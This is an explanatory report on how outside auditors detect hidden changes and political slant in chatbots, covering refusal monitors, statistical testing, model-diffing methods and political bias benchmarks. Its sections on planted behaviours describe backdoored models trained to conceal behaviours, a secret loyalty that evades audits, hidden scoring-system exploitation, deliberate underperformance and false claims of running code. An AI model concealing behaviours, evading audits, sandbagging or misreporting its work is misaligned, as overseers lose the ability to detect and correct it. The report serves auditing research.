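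AI Watchman gives a model a Wikipedia article and tells it to "repeat after me", so a refusal can't be due to ignorance. Overall refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. AI Watchman also found two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1 refused considerably more articles related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject, and the refusals later subsided.

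Both findings are weaker than they seem. The researchers chose about ten articles per topic, so two refusals can raise a topic's refusal rate from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1 often gave odd reasons for refusing, and in its first round 103 of its 166 refusals cited the article's length. From August 15 the monitor shortened such articles and tried again, so its method changed in the same month as the answers about Israel. The retries should have reduced refusals, so they don't explain the increase, but they make the figures harder to compare. Metaxa and Engler, who describe AI Watchman as their own project, write only that refusals on Israel "may have substantially increased" and that such data can't prove a cause.

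*Changing Tunes* reports that the models stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and hedged more over time. The drift was larger for some topics and models and often coincided with new releases. A user who always picks the newest model would see the chatbot change, even if no company had edited an existing version.

Vasilyev's monitor gives the clearest evidence that a model's answers can change while its name stays the same. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5's answers gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the proposed reforms as less contested. A permutation test on whole days checked all 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days out of 29, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 gave a difference as large in either measure. Vasilyev could use the stated cutoff to group the days without looking at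 the judgements, even though a model's statements about itself are unreliable.

On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. The only visible change at first was a renamed menu option. Mistral's scores became milder, and its average confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 moved toward neutral scores for all four administrations on five days between September 15 and 21. At its highest effort setting, 14% of its scores were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the four other days Vasilyev had recorded by September 21. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the month, and the cause is unknown. The scores for Democratic and Republican presidents both moved toward zero, so the episode doesn't look like steering toward a party.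 But it shows that a deployed system's political judgements can change for a week without notice.

### Seven thousand tests

A monitor that runs for months will raise many alarms by chance. Suppose an auditor checks each of 200 questions against a baseline every week for 36 weeks, as a project the size of *Changing Tunes* could. About 360 of those 7,200 tests, or ten a week, will show a change at the 5% level even if the model has stayed the same. An auditor who publishes the most striking one can make a stable model look as if somebody had steered it.

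Testing only one question each week doesn't prevent false alarms. If the 36 weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 7,200 tests, each needs a p-value below about 0.000007, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%. Meeting this stricter limit requires many more answers. In the Crimea example, all three answers changed, and the p-value was still 10%. To get below 0.000007 on a single question, the auditor would need at least 11 answers in each batch, even if every one had changed, and far more if the change were subtle.

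Auditors who can accept a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and allows each successive p-value a higher limit. With the expected share limited to 5%, an auditor who runs 7,200 tests can report 100 changes only if the hundredth p-value is below about 0.0007 (5% × 100/7,200).

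Another approach is to run fewer tests. Kröger and Barkett combine five questions into one test, and an auditor could combine all 200. One test a week for 36 weeks would produce only about two false alarms, but a change confined to three questions might not show up in the average. The betting test's guarantee holds however often the auditor checks the same behaviour, but it doesn't by itself cover 200 separate questions. To cover them, the gambler would have to reach $4,000 on a question, instead of $20, before the auditor reported a change.

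Repeating the questions and testing the new answers is often the most convincing check. If 360 false alarms are retested independently at the 5% level, about 18 remain, and a third test leaves about one. This works only while the suspicious version is still running, so the auditor has to repeat the questions the same day. Waiting to see whether a change lasts is riskier. In their 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that persisted for at least four days. That rule suits permanent replacements, but it would have missed the Opus 5 episode, in which the change never lasted more than two days in a row.

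Auditors must also avoid choosing the dates to fit the data. Vasilyev had noticed the five unusual days by looking at the scores, so testing those days against the rest would have been circular. The published test compares all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all 21 from the release on. Including four ordinary days in the first group weakened the contrast, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed at the 5% level. Fixing the questions, the dates and the limit in advance gives the same protection, as does reporting every test, including those that showed no difference.

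### Personal answers, live search and lost records

Two people may get different answers on the same day because the chatbot has different information about them. Metaxa and Engler point out that most large chatbots now have memory features, which store a user's background, preferences and earlier conversations. Vasilyev used a fresh temporary chat for every run to keep stored information from affecting the results. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't measure the answers given to the many users who have a history with the chatbot.

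Personalisation can also hide a change. If a chatbot starts giving liberals more liberal answers and conservatives more conservative ones, the average may stay the same. Cen and colleagues therefore added statements such as "I am a Democrat" to some of their questions, and found that these affected every model they examined to some degree. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found the same kind of effect spreading between subjects, but only in Grok. After a conversation about abortion, its answers about gun control mirrored the identity the user had revealed. To detect such changes, an auditor needs to script several users, give each the same history before and after the suspected edit, and compare each user's answers separately.

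Live search creates a different problem, because answers can change whenever web pages do. Where an API allows it, the auditor can ask every question with search on and off. If only the answers with search have changed, the cause is probably in the sources or in how the system uses them. Many chat apps don't offer that choice, but the auditor can still save the pages each answer cites and include questions about settled history, which new reporting is unlikely to affect.

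An outsider can show that answers have changed only if someone saved the old ones. Metaxa and Engler note that Google's AI-written search summaries disappear when the user closes the page, and that companies control whatever chat histories survive. Because nobody can fill the gaps afterwards, Cen and colleagues chose to cover many subjects instead of testing one hypothesis thoroughly, and they published the full answers. Full answers are more useful than scores because people can later rescore them with a better method or check them for something nobody suspected at the time. The record should also include the date, the exact prompt, the version name, the settings and the type of account.

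Even a large archive of answers covers only the subjects its builders thought of. If a developer changes a model to protect a politician who became famous in October, the change may not show up in answers to questions written in June. Some auditors therefore also search for differences without a fixed list of questions.

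## How can auditors find a change they did not think to test for?

Suppose a developer retrains its chatbot to play down one senator's fraud conviction. A fixed list of questions will miss the change unless one of them is about that senator. Even then, the list could miss it, because the edit might apply only to questions in Spanish or to users who say they are journalists.

Model diffing methods search for differences between two models without a fixed list of things to test. Some need only the models' answers, while others need the probability of each word, the weights or a record of the activity inside the model. To check such a method, researchers often plant a behaviour by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples) and then see whether the method finds it.

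### Comparing answers

The simplest approach is to give both versions the same varied prompts and have another language model compare the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".

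They compared this with a method that feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model equipped with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns called features. One feature might respond to legal language and another to exclamation marks. If a feature appears much more often when the reader processes the new version's answers, that suggests how the versions differ. The auditor needs access to the reader's internal activity but needs only the answers from the models under test.

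Either method can produce false hypotheses, so Kempf and colleagues checked each one on 500 new prompts. A judge model decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one version's answer, in the other's, or absent from both. They then calculated

frequency = (prompts where the judge saw the behaviour) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the judge saw it in the predicted version) / (prompts where the judge saw it)

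Suppose the hypothesis is that the new version is gentler on the senator. The judge finds a difference on 10 of the 500 prompts, and the new version is gentler in 9 of those 10. The frequency is 2% and the accuracy is 90%. Random guessing on those 10 prompts would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so the auditor should follow up the hypothesis even though it rarely applies. The other three measures were the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the original answers, and ratings from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

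The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. Both found undocumented differences between the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. For example, 13.9% of the preview's answers contained tables, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's. The side-by-side readings described the behaviour in general terms, while the features tended to pick out details such as the vertical bars that make up a table.

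Both methods had mixed results with the planted behaviours. They identified a model that Kempf and colleagues had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Both methods missed a version of Google's Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Few prompts gave the model occasion to show this assumption, and it never stated the assumption in its answers.

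The edit about the senator could go undetected in the same way. If one real prompt in 5,000 mentions the senator, a sample of 1,000 has about an 18% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a single odd answer wouldn't form a group. An auditor can improve the odds by using only political prompts, or by inserting the names of many politicians into the same question. Both methods still require a guess about where to look, but a much broader guess than a questionnaire requires.

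### Agents that write their own questions

A team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, send them to both versions of a model and use the answers to choose the next prompts. The agent's instructions are to treat the two versions as identical until it has strong evidence that they aren't. After at most ten rounds, it must report either a specific difference and when it occurs, or that it found none.

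The team ran the agent 50 times on each of three pairs of Gemini models. Some findings were quirks, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession. Others concerned safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added unrequested suicide-prevention helplines when it refused to help with weapons or violence, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Hardly anyone would have thought to include that difference in a questionnaire. None of the nine published findings was about politics, but another language model had picked those nine as the most interesting, so they don't show what the agent would find if someone told it to look for political changes.

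An agent that keeps looking for differences between two models may eventually report one that is only noise. To measure this, the team gave the agent two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. The team also planted rules in one copy's system prompt, such as replying in French when the user's prompt was under 30 words, and the agent often found them. It described the French rule as applying to prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is nearly the same condition.

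The agent was better at working out what had changed than at working out when the change applied. In one test, a model switched to British spelling if the prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the agent's 50 starting prompts had spelling errors. One run missed the rule and instead reported a difference in how the two models answered "Are you Gemini?". An agent might similarly notice that a new version is gentler about politicians' crimes without discovering that this applies to only one politician. The limit to one politician would be the more important fact for deciding whether the change is a correction or steering.

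Comparing two versions did help. The team planted some very small changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, and gave a second agent access only to the altered model. This second agent scored lower than the diffing agent in almost every test, because without the original it couldn't tell which behaviors were new. But the diffing agent also failed on the Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman. It correctly noticed that the altered model wrote shorter, plainer answers, but that wasn't the change the model's makers had planted.

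### Amplifying differences in probability

An answer shows the words the model chose, but not the probabilities of the words it could have chosen. Suppose a sentence begins "The senator was", and retraining raises the probability of "smeared" as the next word from 0.1% to 1%. Someone reading a few dozen answers will probably not see it. An auditor who can read both versions' probabilities can amplify the difference between them until it appears in the answers.

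A paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, does this with a method it calls adversarial decoding. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives the formula for an earlier, closely related method:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

The scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities, and α sets how strongly the formula amplifies the change. The formula multiplies each word's new probability by (new/old)^α, and the software then rescales the results to add up to one. If all other words keep their relative probabilities, "smeared" goes from 1% to about 9% with α at 1, and to 51% with α at 2. Because this happens at every word, small differences can add up to a slanted paragraph.

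Goodfire tested its method on a small Llama model that it had fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α at only 0.3, it did so once in 30. If α is too large, the text stops making sense. Amplification also greatly overstates how common a behaviour is, so an auditor who gets a slanted paragraph this way learns which direction training pushed the model but still has to check whether ordinary users ever see the slant.

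According to the ICML paper, adversarial decoding can also work without the original model, using a reference model with a prompt about safety instead. This could help when a developer has already withdrawn the old version.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the same probabilities without generating any text. They run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web pages. At each of these 30,000 positions they calculate

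Δ(v) = new score of token v − old score of token v

and note the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A model that someone has trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of an article about football, and the count reveals this.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what AI scoring systems reward, and then trained to conceal this. One claim was that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The top tokens included "chocolate" and were related to at least a third of the 52 claims. With Spanish or multilingual text, words for colours appeared, which pointed to a claim that applied only to answers in Spanish. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of text.

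Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. Without that list, nobody could have guessed from the token "math" the claim that answers score better if they reassure the user that maths is hard. In a political audit, an auditor who saw a senator's surname near the top of the token list would know whom to ask about, but not whether the new model's answers about the senator were kinder or harsher.

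### Splitting the change in the weights

Someone who has both versions' weights can subtract one set from the other. A model's weights come in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in each matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern (v) in the activity entering the matrix and pushes the output in one direction (u) with strength σ. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) splits into a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), with strength 4, and a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with strength 2.

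The ICML paper's second method, SVD rank truncation, takes only the strongest piece of each weight change and adds it to the old weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about the same method, explains that when researchers plant a behaviour and then train the model to deny it, the strongest piece might hold the behaviour and the weaker pieces might hold the denial. If so, a model with only the strongest piece should admit to the behaviour when asked.

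The post tests this on 56 models with planted behaviours that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released for comparing auditing methods. An agent read each stripped-down model's replies to 15 questions and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. The post calls its explanation unverified. In the post's test of the model with the 52 false claims, the strongest piece alone revealed none of them, and the three strongest together revealed three. A real update changes many behaviours at once, so it probably resembles that model more than the ones with a single planted behaviour.

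*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) also uses the weights. It trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has changed. Researchers train the add-on on changes they already know. The method is still a proof of concept.

### Features that only one model has

Anthropic's researchers have extended the idea of features to pairs of models with different designs, whose weights nobody can simply subtract. A crosscoder, the tool they use, learns one dictionary of features for both models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to treat every feature as shared, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divide the dictionary in advance:

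activity in model A ≈ shared features + features reserved for A

activity in model B ≈ shared features + features reserved for B

Training adjusts all the features to minimize the total squared error of the two approximations. A feature reserved for A is not used to reconstruct B, so training does not push it to fit both. In the main experiments, 5% of the dictionary was reserved for exclusive features.

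Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. To test what each feature does, they replaced the model's internal activity h with h + c·d while the model wrote, where d is the feature's direction. A positive c turns the feature up and a negative c turns it down.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Turned up | Turned down |
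|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses | A more truthful answer |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | The same | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusals | Refuses even a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts protected texts but mostly makes them up |

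This test matters because a feature can respond to a subject without affecting what the model writes about it. One of Qwen's exclusive features responded to text about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and one of Llama's responded to text about conflicts with Native Americans. Turning these features up or down had no consistent effect. Adjusting the Communist Party feature, however, strongly changed Qwen's answers across 30 prompts, while the equivalent adjustment in Llama did almost nothing.

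These are the best examples from a long list, and most of the exclusive features on it didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched the list for worrying descriptions. Earlier research had led them to expect the ideological features, but the copyright feature surprised them. When they repeated the training with other settings and random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that fine-tuning can make an old feature look new by rotating its direction.

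The bigger problem for studying edits is that the method had trouble in early trials comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an auditor needs after a suspicious update. The published findings are about differences between companies' models, so they aren't evidence that any company changed its model.

The features don't show that anyone intended the difference, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where they came from. Qwen's feature could come from training meant to satisfy regulators or from Chinese text in the training data, as could DeepSeek's favourable answers about China. Llama's feature is just as ambiguous, since a model that learns largely from American websites could pick up American exceptionalism without anyone at Meta wanting it to. Anyone who treats the Qwen feature as proof of an order from the Chinese government would also have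 to treat the Llama feature as proof of an order from the US government.

### Planted aims and secret loyalties

Researchers can directly compare levels of access by planting behaviours in models and testing whether auditors find them. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models in total. An investigating agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

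| What the agent could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
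| Chat, plus an adjustment of internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The agent did best with tools that need no access to the weights, as long as a helper model supplied plenty of varied inputs. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that use the models' internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. The agent often received useful evidence but misread it or investigated something else. For example, adjusting the models' internal activity to increase honesty produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

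How the researchers had planted a behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor would have no answer key and would have to test each one.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues recount an earlier game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting its scoring system. Kocher and colleagues describe another in which a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tests, and classified only one of the five correctly.

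In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted the behaviour closest to the example of the invented senator. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of such conversations, and in at most 2.5% when either the politician or the user's views were different. On everyday requests, their word probabilities barely differed from those of the original models.

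Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors different amounts of information and tried five ways of getting the model to reveal the loyalty, including direct questions and half-written answers. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist never detected it, nor did those who also knew what kind of user triggered it. Those who knew the politician's name detected it in 0–17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the size of the model. When the planted examples made up at most an eighth of the training data, they detected it in no more than about 3% of attempts.

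Even an auditor who knows both the politician and the trigger needs a comparison. When automated audits were given both, the smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of them, but the same model did so in 70% before the loyalty was planted. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated their audits of the middle-sized model with four other politicians' names. With one set of techniques, the right name produced the behaviour 18% of the time and the others 4% to 8%. An outsider could run the same check on a list of possible beneficiaries and triggers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty beneficiaries and 20 triggers make 600 pairs, which would take 12,000 conversations at 20 per pair.

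It was much easier to find the loyalty in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted, compared with one of three when the share was about 3%. An inspector with the data could start by investigating those conversations, although a careful attacker might write examples that look harmless. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that use the model's weights or internal activity.

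Another option is to train the suspected behaviour into the model on purpose and see how easily it learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found that a model that already has a hidden behaviour needs to change fewer of its numbers to show it everywhere. They calculated

R = (score after training a fraction of the numbers) / (score after training all of them)

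Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but ordinary prompts rarely reveal this. When Kane and colleagues trained only 5% of the model's parameters, R was 0.64 for that behaviour. R was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search hadn't found in the model. To use this method, an auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The method might therefore suit testing for a suspected loyalty, although Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with others in a realistic audit.

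### How planted changes differ from real ones

A planted behaviour can be easier to find than a real edit. Researchers usually plant a single behaviour with concentrated training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this alters a small, readable part of the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how readable the change is depends strongly on the training method. Developers instead train on a mix of many kinds of data. Kocher and colleagues imitated this by adding unrelated text, and their method still found relevant words when there was twice as much unrelated text as planted material.

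Planting can also make the search harder. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that planting a behavior can damage a model's general abilities, which gives auditors a large but irrelevant difference to find. Something like this seems to have happened with the Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman. Researchers also train many of these models to deny the planted behavior, which a developer fixing an honest mistake has no reason to do.

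Success rates from planted cases are therefore better for ranking tools than for predicting how often an auditor would catch a real edit. They also measure only whether the auditor found the planted behaviour. A real release may introduce hundreds of genuine differences, most of them harmless, and the auditor has to decide which ones matter.

### What an outsider can do through an API

| Method | What it needs | With only an API |
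|---|---|---|
| A model reads paired answers | Answers from both versions to the same prompts | Works, even after the old version has gone, if someone saved its answers |
| Diffing agents | Both versions running | Works until the company withdraws the old version |
| Adversarial decoding, Diff Mining | Scores for the possible next words | Works fully only if the API reveals enough of them |
| Limited fine-tuning | Control over how much of the model to train | Would need changes to companies' fine-tuning services |
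| SVD rank truncation, crosscoders | The weights | Impossible for closed models |

Chauvin and colleagues found that most hosted models don't reveal word probabilities. A service that does may list only the most likely words, which isn't enough for Diff Mining because it looks for small probability increases anywhere in the vocabulary. Auditors can use every method in the table on downloadable models, but this tests only the weights, not the system prompt, filters or search results that a hosting company adds.

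Outsiders have the best chance of finding an unexpected change in a closed model while the company offers both versions through its API. A diffing agent can question the two side by side, and the auditor can focus it on politics with starting prompts about many politicians, companies and countries. Its findings are only leads, which the auditor should confirm with new questions and the statistical tests used for a known list. Chat apps often have no such overlap, because the company replaces the old model for everyone at once. The auditor then has only saved answers to work with and cannot use a diffing agent.

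## How is political slant measured, and against what baseline?

Suppose an auditor has shown that a chatbot's new version argues for lower taxes more often than the old one did. The auditor needs a scale to call that a move to the right, and also needs a zero point to call either version slanted. Someone has to choose that zero point. The same model can look left-wing on one scale and balanced on another.

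### Quizzes that force a choice

Many researchers give models a quiz written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

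Many models don't pick any of the four answers when they aren't told to choose one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% argued both sides. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by telling models to choose, so they measured answers that the models wouldn't normally have given.

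The wording of the question also affects the score. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. The gap between these two results is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020.

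The question format also changed the answers. When asked to take a clear stance in a blog post or a podcast, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and it never switched from disagreement to agreement. Two thirds of the changes on economic questions were toward the right, so some of its left-wing score came from the format. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the checks would have to be repeated to confirm that.

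Translating a political quiz may also change a model's score, because the model learns each language from different text, and that text includes far more state media in some languages than in others.

Defenders of the quizzes point out that different quizzes tend to find a slant in the same direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this argument to justify the Political Compass, while accepting that it measures only fixed-choice answers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three quizzes ten times each, and almost all of the models scored in the libertarian left of the Political Compass. The scores were also stable, with differences between models accounting for over 90% of the variation on most axes and chance for the rest.

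A stable score on a political test can still be mislabeled. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the social axis of the Political Compass barely correlated (0.05) with another quiz's measure of attitudes to authority, but correlated fairly strongly (−0.64) with its measure of cultural progressivism. A model that scores as "libertarian" on the Political Compass may simply be socially progressive.

Giving a model a single political position also hides differences between topics. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, tested models on 19 economic statements from the same quiz, and the left-leaning models took right-leaning positions on 27.6% of them. About half of these models' positions reversed when the researchers added an argument for or against the statement. By contrast, Khetan and Khetan, in *PoliticsBench*, found that eight models committed themselves more firmly as role-played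 scenarios went on.

These faults matter less when an auditor compares two versions of one model. If the wording and settings stay the same, much of the error affects both versions equally and cancels out. This doesn't work if the update changes how often the model refuses to answer the quiz.

### Mirrored requests and graded answers

Another method is to make the same request from opposite political sides and compare the answers. A tester might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and then one in favour of the Republicans'. This doesn't require the model to reveal an opinion or the tester to decide which policy is better.

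Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Some prompts ask for essays or analysis, others for jokes and stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. It also recorded refusals and whether an answer acknowledged opposing views.

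| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's, which asks for even-handedness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's, which asks for even-handedness |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

Anthropic wrote the prompts and the grading instructions, and its own model did the grading. The company also had a commercial reason to do well, because AI companies then had to deal with the Trump administration's new purchasing rules (Fortune, 2025). Even so, two rivals scored higher than Claude. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because Claude had instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

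To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a vague answer counts as fair treatment.

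Two graders can also agree because they share a slant. When Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models label news articles, the models often called neutral articles left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but 2.0% of far-right ones. Labelling news is a different task from comparing paired answers, but the result is a good reason to have people with different political views check a sample of any model's grades.

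Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. A Claude model again did the grading. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. Each topic has nine pairs on average, so an edit that spoiled every answer on one topic would lower the overall score by only 0.7 percentage points.

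OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how emotionally charged the question is. Its prompts, about 500 in total with five on each of 100 topics, range from charged liberal questions through neutral ones to charged conservative ones. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

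In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI wrote the questions, the grading instructions and a set of reference answers based on its Model Spec. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

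OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses such as recipes, homework help and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, almost 1% of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate. The test also excludes answers that use web search.

Neither company's headline score shows whether a slant is left-wing or right-wing. If a developer replaced a left-wing slant with an equally strong right-wing one, both scores could stay the same. An auditor looking for steering would need the individual answers, or at least separate results for left-wing and right-wing prompts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a comparison of seven chatbots by an American think tank, criticizes OpenAI for giving no way to reproduce its test. Anthropic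 has released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with a different grader.

### The Washington Post's test

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test that The Washington Post ran through the companies' APIs. The Post used more than two dozen questions by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A reporter then marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

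OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and gave only right-leaning arguments once. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable.

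OpenAI and Google replied that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that few people use its products this way. The most obvious weakness is the 30-word limit, which is barely enough to state one position and give a reason, so a model that would normally present both sides has to drop one.

One critic repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model the Post had used, and got similar results with the Post's instructions. The share of purely left-leaning answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. The critic then removed questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, and the share fell to 16%. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 38% to zero over the same steps.

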